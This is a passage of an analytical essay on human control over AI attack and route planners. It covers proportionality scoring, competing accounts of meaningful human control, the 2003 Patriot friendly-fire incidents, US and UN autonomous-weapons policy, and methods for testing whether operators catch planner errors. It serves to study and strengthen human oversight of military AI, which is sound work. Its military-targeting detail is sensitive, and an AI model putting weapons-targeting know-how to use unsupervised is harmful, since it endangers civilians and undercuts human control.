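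Proportionality is harder to show on a screen. Suppose the planner scores each attack as the percentage chance of destroying the truck minus a weight, w, for each expected civilian death. Plan A scores 90 − 4w and Plan B scores 60 − w. With a weight of 5, the planner recommends Plan A by 70 to 55. The plans score the same when w is 10, and Plan B scores higher at any greater weight. With a weight of 100, Plan A scores −310 and Plan B scores −40. Doing nothing scores zero and would be better than either, but a planner that only ranks attacks would still recommend Plan B.

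The law does not set a value for w, and no agreed formula converts civilian deaths into military advantage. The advantage depends on what the truck was about to do. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded base achieves much more than destroying one that is being taken to be scrapped. The legal test also applies to each attack separately, so Plan B may be clearly better than Plan A and still be excessive, and therefore unlawful.

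A second plan can still help an operator comply with the law. Article 57 requires attackers to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, as far as is feasible. When several military targets would give a similar advantage, it also requires them to choose the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians least. If Plan B had an 88% chance of success and one expected death, Plan A would be hard to justify. An operator who saw only Plan A might not know that a safer attack was possible.

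The operator does not have to make all these judgements alone. In a planned attack, intelligence staff may identify the target, specialists estimate the harm, a lawyer advises and a commander decides. By the time two plans reach the operator, only the timing and the choice of aircraft may be left to decide. This division of work can be reasonable if someone actually made the earlier judgements and they still hold. The same duty of precaution requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. Someone therefore has to keep watching the target after the commander approves the attack, in case a school bus stops beside the truck.

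### Five accounts of adequate human control

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the UN debate in 2013. Its paper *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) calls for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the possibility of intervention, and accountability. It rejects the idea that pressing a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target amounts to control. For the truck, the operator would need to understand the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and have time to act on that knowledge, but the display's three rows of figures provide far too little information for this.

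The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The user may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. An operator who approves an attack on one particular truck isn't using an autonomous weapon in this sense, because a person chose the target, though the ordinary legal duties still apply. If the approval instead allowed the aircraft to attack any similar truck for the next hour, the system would qualify. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Its proposed restrictions include limits on the types of target, the area and the duration.

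Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) sets three conditions for such control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure they act lawfully. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the military must have trained the operators, so that control is effective. Horowitz and Scharre compare these conditions with how people use existing weapons, many of which nobody can steer or recall after launch. By that standard, the operator would not need to watch the truck until impact, but would need good grounds for believing it was a rocket launcher.

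In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a more philosophical account of human control, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A designer could test this by changing one of those facts. If a school bus stops beside the truck and neither the planner nor the operator would do anything differently, the system fails. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions trace back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. That person need not be the operator, and adding an operator who does not understand the planner would not satisfy the condition.

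Mary Cummings, who led the OPS-USERS experiments, doubts that an operator's decision in the moment is the best safeguard. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), she argues for rigorously certifying systems because people's perception and judgment are unreliable under pressure. For the truck, she would care more about how often the software mistakes other vehicles for launchers in similar conditions than about whether an operator clicked to approve.

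The next table applies the five accounts to three versions of the choice. In the first, the operator has ten minutes, live video and a patrol nearby, but nobody has properly tested the planner. In the second, testers have certified the planner for this type of target and a commander approved the truck as a target an hour ago, but the operator clicks within five seconds. In the third, one click lets a certified system attack any similar truck for an hour. The verdicts follow from each account's conditions, but none of the accounts covers these cases.

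| Account | Careful operator, untested planner | Quick click, certified planner, approved truck | One click for any similar truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails, because the technology may be unreliable | Doubtful, because the click adds no judgement | Fails, because nobody judges each attack |
| ICRC | Not an autonomous weapon, and someone can make the legal judgements | Not an autonomous weapon, but someone must check for changes | An autonomous weapon that needs strict limits |
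| Horowitz and Scharre | Fails, because of the lack of testing | Could pass if the commander's information is still good and the operator has it | Could pass where the operator knows enough about the area and the weapon |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Doubtful, because perhaps nobody understands the planner | Passes if the system would respond to the bus and a responsible person understands it | Passes on the same conditions, which are harder to meet |
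| Cummings | Fails, because of the lack of certification | Could pass | Could pass within the certified conditions |

The accounts differ most on the quick click. Article 36 holds that people must judge each individual attack, while Cummings would accept judgement that people exercised earlier, during testing. The experiments described earlier partly support her view, because people accepted roughly a quarter to a third of the planner's wrong recommendations even when the answer was on the map. But certification has limits too. Testers can measure how often software mistakes a water truck for a launcher, but they cannot certify in the same way that a planner judges "excessive" harm correctly, because experts may disagree about the right answer. They also cannot test every situation that an enemy might create to fool the software.

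### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how hard it can be for a trained crew to correct a machine. Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet in April, killing three airmen. Unlike an operator choosing between two plans, each crew had something closer to a single proposal to approve or refuse, and the system could also fire automatically.

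In the Tornado case, the Patriot computer classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the crew saw this classification and a track that appeared to be coming towards them, and got no reply to their electronic "friend or foe" query. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

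The two indications came from separate sources, which failed for different reasons. The classification was wrong because the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, covering many missiles from around the world rather than just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The missing reply probably resulted from a fault in the Tornado's own equipment. Both sources supported the same wrong answer, although evidence from a separate source is usually a good check.

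The crew could have checked very little in that minute. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so they relied on a radio link through another battery. They lacked a wider picture of the aircraft in the area and the codes for one of the friend-or-foe modes. The inquiry concluded that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed very dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar.

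The crew's training did not help much either, because it had concentrated on recognising general types of threat rather than threats specific to Iraq or false alarms. Better information on the screen would have been of limited use to a crew that had never practised deciding that the computer was wrong.

In the Hornet case, the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the earlier accident, crews kept their launchers on standby to prevent unwanted firing. When a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. By this account, people decided to ready the launchers, but no one separately decided to shoot at that track. Whether a person controlled the weapon therefore depended on what it did by default after that order.

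A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot faced only nine ballistic missile attacks. When aircraft outnumber missiles by this much, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the warnings false. Suppose Patriot units had tracked every sortie and mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, an error rate invented for illustration. They would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the warnings would have been false. A system that works well under heavy missile attack can therefore be dangerous when the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

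The task force found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. It recommended more operator involvement. Cummings could reasonably reply that the crew that shot down the Tornado was involved, and that better testing against the conditions in Iraq could have shown that the criteria were too broad before anyone had only a minute to decide. The case supports both remedies, because the crew needed better information and connections, and someone else needed to correct the criteria beforehand.

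### Who answers for the choice

One argument for keeping a person in the decision is that the person may have information the planner lacks. The operator might recognise the warehouse from a patrol's message about families sheltering there. People can also refuse an order or delay because something seems wrong, even if no rule covers it. A legal duty to take care makes sense only for someone who can understand and act on it, so the process must include such a person.

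The other main argument is accountability. Investigators can ask an operator why they chose Plan A, compare the answer with what was on the screen, and punish recklessness. They cannot do this with planning software. Current US policy also places responsibility on people. A Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also places accountability for military AI within the chain of command.

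An operator can be named as responsible for a mistake that they could not have prevented. Suppose the planner labels a water truck as a launcher, shows no image and gives the operator 15 seconds to choose. After the attack, the log will show that the operator selected Plan A. The engineers can use that record to blame the operator, who can reply that the planner's label was wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

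The opposite problem is that no individual may be legally to blame. Serious war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an operator who honestly believed a false label would often lack it. The person who set the software's threshold may have had no particular attack in mind. Requiring a click would then give the appearance of accountability without making anyone likely to face consequences, although the state could still be responsible for an unlawful attack.

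The Tornado inquiry is a better model because it examined the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing communications and the aircraft's equipment, as well as the crew's decision. A two-plan system could make such an inquiry easier by recording who approved the target, who set the weights, what the screen showed and how long the operator had. The operator would still be responsible for ignoring a clear warning, but not for a fault that only someone else could have found.

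### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to most of the search plans in the two-plan experiments.

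For weapons, the directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A system that cannot keep within the intended time and area must end the attack or request more input from the operator. The interface must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The data sources and technology must be transparent to the relevant staff. These requirements are sensible for a two-plan display, but the directive sets no minimum decision time and no minimum rate at which operators must catch bad recommendations.

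Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. The Defense Department official quoted by NOTUS said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the previous version never used the phrase "human in the loop" and did not ban autonomous weapons, according to a CSIS think-tank analysis, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 version also allows them, subject to review. "Appropriate" judgement has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

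The operator's click strongly affects how the directive classifies a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing but not this approval.

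If the truck system's designers removed the operator's click and let the system carry out its own recommendation, it would become autonomous and would normally need senior review. With the click, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, even if operators accepted every recommendation within two seconds. The directive does not specify how much an operator must know to have "selected" a target that software found, labelled and recommended. According to Just Security's article, it is also unclear where AI systems that propose courses of action fit in these categories.

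Target groups raise a similar problem. In the article's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks in the area. In a two-plan system, even a careful operator may have compared the plans for a situation that no longer exists.

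The directive's coverage also has gaps. It applies only to the Department of Defense, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. It also exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or mass attacks. That exemption covers material targets, not people, and seems to fit air-defence systems similar to Patriot.

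The text may have changed since 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Other policy is also moving towards less direct human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person remains in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine describes a possible future, not current practice, but in that future a person would monitor an attack and might stop it, instead of deciding whether to start it.

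### Reviewing a flight planner and a targeting system

Whether an operator can exercise judgement depends partly on what the military asks for when it buys the software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) compared how the Defense Department's software-buying rules would apply to two hypothetical programmes. One calculates fuel-efficient routes for aircraft. The other uses machine learning to combine images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human operator.

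They followed both programmes through the planning stage and examined the guidance on data, testing, cybersecurity, later updates and human oversight. For the targeting system, they rated the guidance on testing as explicit and the guidance on the other four areas, including human oversight, as partial. For the route planner, they considered the ordinary rules generally sufficient.

Lugo and Davis explain the difference in oversight by what each reviewer has to do. A route reviewer checks that the software calculated the route correctly from known inputs such as fuel, weight and weather. A targeting operator has to supervise recommendations that are only probably right, recognise when the system is outside the conditions it was built for, and have real authority to override it or switch it off. The buying rules do not require a plan for this oversight or a review to confirm that it is possible.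 Lugo and Davis warn that a programme could therefore field a targeting system without documented limits or a technical means of overriding it.

The comparison is useful, but the two systems differ in both their software and their use of force. The route planner uses fixed rules and has no weapon, while the targeting system uses machine learning and leads to attacks. Either kind of software could propose a harmless search or an attack on the truck, and the attack would require legal judgement in both cases. An operator could easily repeat a fixed-rule planner's arithmetic, but that would not show whether the truck was a military target or whether the expected deaths were excessive.

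The account of the route planner is also somewhat optimistic. An operator can confirm that the software calculated a route correctly and still miss a storm that nobody reported, or an objective that does not match the commander's order. The study analyses policy documents using invented programmes, and one analyst assigned all the ratings. It is decent evidence of a gap in the buying rules, but it does not measure how often operators would catch either system's mistakes.

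### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on possible elements of an international agreement. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements did not settle whether an agreement would be legally binding.

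Many governments wanted the convention's review conference in November 2026 to start negotiations. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiating a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict these weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

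The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend two years developing an agreement and will recommend whether it should be binding. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, and the existing law of armed conflict continues to apply.

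Even a binding agreement might not cover the choice between two attack plans. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and in the truck system a person chooses the plan with a click. Coverage would depend largely on how the agreement described the human role. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, writes that one delegation thinks states should prohibit systems that do not allow for meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A rule with that wording could cover the truck system if the operator had only a label and 15 seconds, but a rule that required only a person's approval of the target probably could not.

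## Measuring whether the operator's choice catches errors

Requiring a person to approve each plan does not ensure that they will notice a bad one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes that simply adding a human to a decision "does not inherently ensure better outcomes". Anyone who wants to count the operator's choice as a safeguard needs to measure how many bad plans and how many good plans it stops.

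Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to judge human overseers in general, as researchers do to score the two-plan task. They define effective oversight as reliably detecting errors and intervening effectively. An operator who spots a missing storm but runs out of time to select Plan B has detected the error without intervening.

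### When the operator makes the results worse

Suppose that exactly one of the two plans is right on every mission. The planner's reliability is r, the operator's hit rate is H and the correct rejection rate is C. The share of missions that end with the right plan is then:

joint accuracy = rH + (1 − r)C

If the vehicles carried out every recommendation automatically, the share would be r. The next table compares the two for an invented operator with H = 0.95 and C = 0.65.

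| Reliability | Automatic acceptance | With the operator | Bad plans stopped per 1,000 missions | Good plans rejected per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.920 | 65 | 45 |
| 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 46 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.947 | 6.5 | 49.5 |

The operator improves accuracy as long as they stop more bad plans than good ones. Let r be the share of the planner's plans that are good, C the share of bad plans the operator stops, and H the share of good plans the operator accepts. The operator breaks even when (1 − r)C = r(1 − H), which gives r = C / (C + 1 − H), or about 0.929 here. If the planner is more reliable than that, this operator makes the average result worse.

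The same calculation works for the student operators that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested. At their rates without confidence labels, the planner's break-even accuracy would be about 83% with the simplest display and 89% with the fullest. A planner that was right 95% of the time would do better without those students, unless their rates changed.

Accuracy counts every wrong choice as equally bad. At a reliability of 0.99, the hypothetical operator stops 65 bad plans in 10,000 missions and rejects 495 good ones, or about 7.6 good plans for each bad one. If wrongly accepting a plan does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, the operator still reduces the total harm. Rejecting a good plan might delay a search by a few minutes, while accepting a bad one might lose an aircraft in a storm. Average accuracy also stays the same whether the 65 bad plans would have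 wasted some fuel or killed someone, so it can't be the only measure.

Rejecting good advice can do more harm than accepting bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

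H and C may also change with reliability, so rates measured at 0.90 may not hold at 0.99. Suppose the operator gets used to the better planner and accepts plans more readily, so that H rises to 0.99 and C falls to 0.40. Joint accuracy is then 0.984. This more complacent operator does less harm overall than the original one, unless a wrongly accepted plan does more than about 16 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected one. Whoever commissions a test should therefore estimate both harms before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose estimates that make the existing arrangement look good.

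### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure whether operators catch errors is to plant errors in the plans and count how many they catch. The test should include every kind of fault the planner might have in service, because operators may catch some kinds much more often than others.

| Planted fault | What could expose it | The right response |
|---|---|---|
| The planner omits a storm that is on the map | Comparing the planner's figures with the map | Choose Plan B |
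| The planner's weights contradict the commander's order | The order, in an earlier message | Choose Plan B |
| A storm is missing from every display | A patrol near the route, if the operator asks | Ask, then choose Plan B |
| Both plans use a flooded road | A message from a driver | Reject both plans |
| The planner makes a harmless mistake | Comparing the planner's figures with the map | Choose Plan A and report the mistake |

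Testers should report each row separately. Suppose operators catch 65% of the errors that the map can expose but miss all the errors that no display shows. If errors in service are split equally between the two kinds, C is about 33% rather than 65%, and the break-even reliability falls from 0.929 to about 0.87. A test that planted only visible errors would make the operator's choice look like a much better safeguard than it is.

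Sometimes nobody the operator can contact knows about the storm. No operator can catch that error, but it still belongs in the estimate of C, because more training or a better display won't help anyone catch it.

The formula doesn't apply when both plans are bad. The test needs to let operators refuse both, or someone who notices the flooded road can't show it. Testers should also count how often operators refuse both plans when one is sound, since an operator who always refuses would catch every flooded road.

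Wrong plans should be rare in the test. Gegoff and colleagues found that participants with the fullest display caught fewer wrong plans when the planner was more reliable. A test in which a third of the plans are wrong may therefore give too high a value of C for a planner that is nearly always right. The test should also withhold immediate feedback, which operators in service rarely get.

The test should use trained operators with their usual messages, monitoring duties and shift lengths, and give them missions they could expect to get. Breaking Defense reported that missions in the third DASH event took crews outside their "comfort zone". Missions like that don't measure how well crews check plans on an ordinary day.

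Testers also need a comparison group that handles the same missions without a recommendation. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. The aid modestly improved performance when it worked. When it failed to flag something, people who had it missed events that people without it would have caught. Without such a comparison, testers might blame operators' carelessness for errors that the recommendation caused. Gegoff and colleagues could not make this comparison because their participants had too few missions without the planner.

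The record should include what operators inspected as well as what they chose. Software can log which messages they opened, which details they requested and whom they called, and eye tracking can show what they looked at. If a storm makes one plan wrong and an operator rejects that plan without ever looking at the storm, the operator probably guessed. Testers can ask operators for their reasons afterwards, but if they ask after every mission, operators will start to check more carefully because they expect the question.

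Some of this testing can continue in service. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In a two-plan system, if the operator chose the planted plan, the software would have to block it immediately and substitute a sound one. A fault in that software could send vehicles out on the bad plan, so planted attack plans should be used only in a simulator. Knowing that some errors are planted may also make operators more alert, which is useful, but the measured rate of catching errors may then hold only while the planting continues.

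### How many errors a test needs

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often operators catch errors. If they catch 13 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 65%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so they might catch fewer than half of all errors.

| Errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Missions needed to meet this many errors naturally, at 99% reliability |
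|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 43% to 82% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 65 | 55% to 74% | 10,000 |
| 350 | 228 | 60% to 70% | 35,000 |

An operator who catches all 30 errors in a test could still have a true miss rate near 10%. Operators who miss 10% of errors would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30). That miss rate could be far too high if the planner proposes attacks.

Comparing two displays requires even more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 75% in the share of errors operators catch, testers would need about 330 errors with each display. This helps explain why experiments so often find no significant change in correct rejections.

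These calculations treat every error as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment, the students' correct rejection rates had a standard deviation of at least 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 9 points, since each student saw 25 wrong recommendations per display. If operators vary this much, a test with 350 errors shared among 35 people would estimate the average to within about 8 points, instead of 5. A good average can also hide several people who catch fewer than half the errors. A commander needs to know who they are, but ten errors per person are too few to identify them.

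Waiting for errors to occur naturally is slow. At 99% reliability, collecting 30 errors takes about 3,000 missions, or 120 shifts of 25 missions each. Somebody also has to discover that each plan was wrong, which is hardest when the operator accepted it and nothing obviously went wrong.

Planting errors saves time only if they are more common than natural ones, which conflicts with keeping them rare. At one error in 20 missions, 30 errors take 600 missions, or 20 for each of 30 operators. That is practical, but the planner will seem 95% reliable instead of 99%, so operators may check it more than they would in service. Testers can reduce this problem by giving operators a long run of sound plans first. They could also repeat the test with different error rates to see whether operators catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

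### How far student results carry over

Most of the evidence about the two-plan task comes from students, and even studies about soldiers often don't test any. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) conclude that displays that make an agent more transparent could improve soldiers' trust and awareness. But their 45 participants were college students, whose scores on questions about the situation did not differ significantly between displays.

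Kahn and colleagues made a more direct comparison with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in an earlier international survey.

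On the easier identifications, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and trust in AI, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The two groups failed to switch to correct advice almost equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. However, those figures seem to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

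Training may be why the cadets did better, but there are other possible explanations. The cadets got 77% of the practice identifications right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but that may not fully account for such a large gap. The public took the survey in 2022, and the cadets took it in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also still students, with an average age of just under 23.

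The task also differs from choosing between plans because participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Those who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch, so the 8% does not mean that cadets caught 92% of the errors. Encouragingly, cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when they learned that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

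Experience doesn't always protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, but another in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In the study by Layton and co-workers, some airline pilots took the computer's poor route despite having thousands of hours of flying experience.

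Studies with professionals often don't measure whether operators catch errors. Roth and Schulte tested ten military helicopter pilots who averaged nearly 2,500 flight hours, but the published results cover workload, awareness and speed, not whether the pilots rejected deliberately bad plans. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists experiments with experts in fields such as nuclear plant control and ship navigation, in which transparency generally improved performance. But those experts were often supervising a system or stepping in when necessary, not accepting or rejecting separate proposals.

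In *Leading the Convoy*, researchers had 126 undergraduates and 29 members of special operations forces choose a convoy route when a human adviser and an automated tool disagreed. Using the same task for both groups is a good design, but the effect of military experience is still hard to isolate. The undergraduates had a mean age of 19 and the special operations members 38, so age could account for any difference between them.

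Experiments with students are still a cheap way to find out which displays are worth testing properly, but their values of H and C can't safely be used to decide whether to rely on trained operators. Trained operators know more about weather and vehicles, but they also have other duties and may have seen the planner succeed hundreds of times, so their catch rate could be higher or lower than the students'.

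An organisation should therefore test the operators who will do the job. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. For this task, a standard could require operators to explain which faults they cannot detect from the planner's display, and then to find planted examples of those they can.

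### Signs of a failing check in service

Logs from real missions can show that something may be wrong, but rarely what. Suppose a planner is right 99% of the time. An operator who rejects exactly the wrong plans and one who rejects 1 plan in 100 at random both accept 99% of plans, but the first catches every bad plan and the second catches about 1% of them.

| Sign in the log | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
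|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total acceptance | The operator approves without checking | The planner is nearly always right | Plant errors |
| Decisions faster than anyone could read the evidence | The operator is guessing or following the recommendation | The operator read the messages before the plans arrived | Compare the decision time with when each message was opened |
| The operator never opens Plan B's details | The choice has become approval of Plan A | The main map already shows what matters | Ask the operator to explain some recent choices |
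| Acceptance rises during busy periods or late in a shift | Workload or fatigue is reducing checks | Those periods have more routine missions | Compare missions of the same type |
| One operator rejects far fewer plans than colleagues | That operator is complacent | That operator gets easier missions | Give everyone the same test missions |
| Rejections drop after a software update | Operators trust the new version too much | The update fixed the faults they were catching | Repeat the planted errors with the new version |

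Very fast decisions are a particularly useful sign that an operator is not reading the plans. Gegoff and colleagues excluded three participants who answered more than 5% of missions in under a second, because they did not seem to be taking the task seriously. Excluding them makes sense in a study of displays, but a test of a safeguard should keep such participants in the results, because clicking without reading is one of the failures the test is meant to find.

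Independent reviewers can also re-examine some accepted plans, with plenty of time and without knowing what the operator chose, but a random sample will turn up very few mistakes. With the original hypothetical operator and a planner that is 99% reliable, 1,000 accepted plans would contain about four bad ones. Reviewing missions where a later weather report or message contradicted one of the planner's assumptions would be more efficient, although it would still miss errors that nobody reported.

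Managers should not turn these signs into targets. Operators who must reject at least 2% of plans can meet the quota by rejecting good ones, and they can wait out a minimum decision time without checking anything. The logged figures would then improve, but the vehicles would carry out just as many bad plans.
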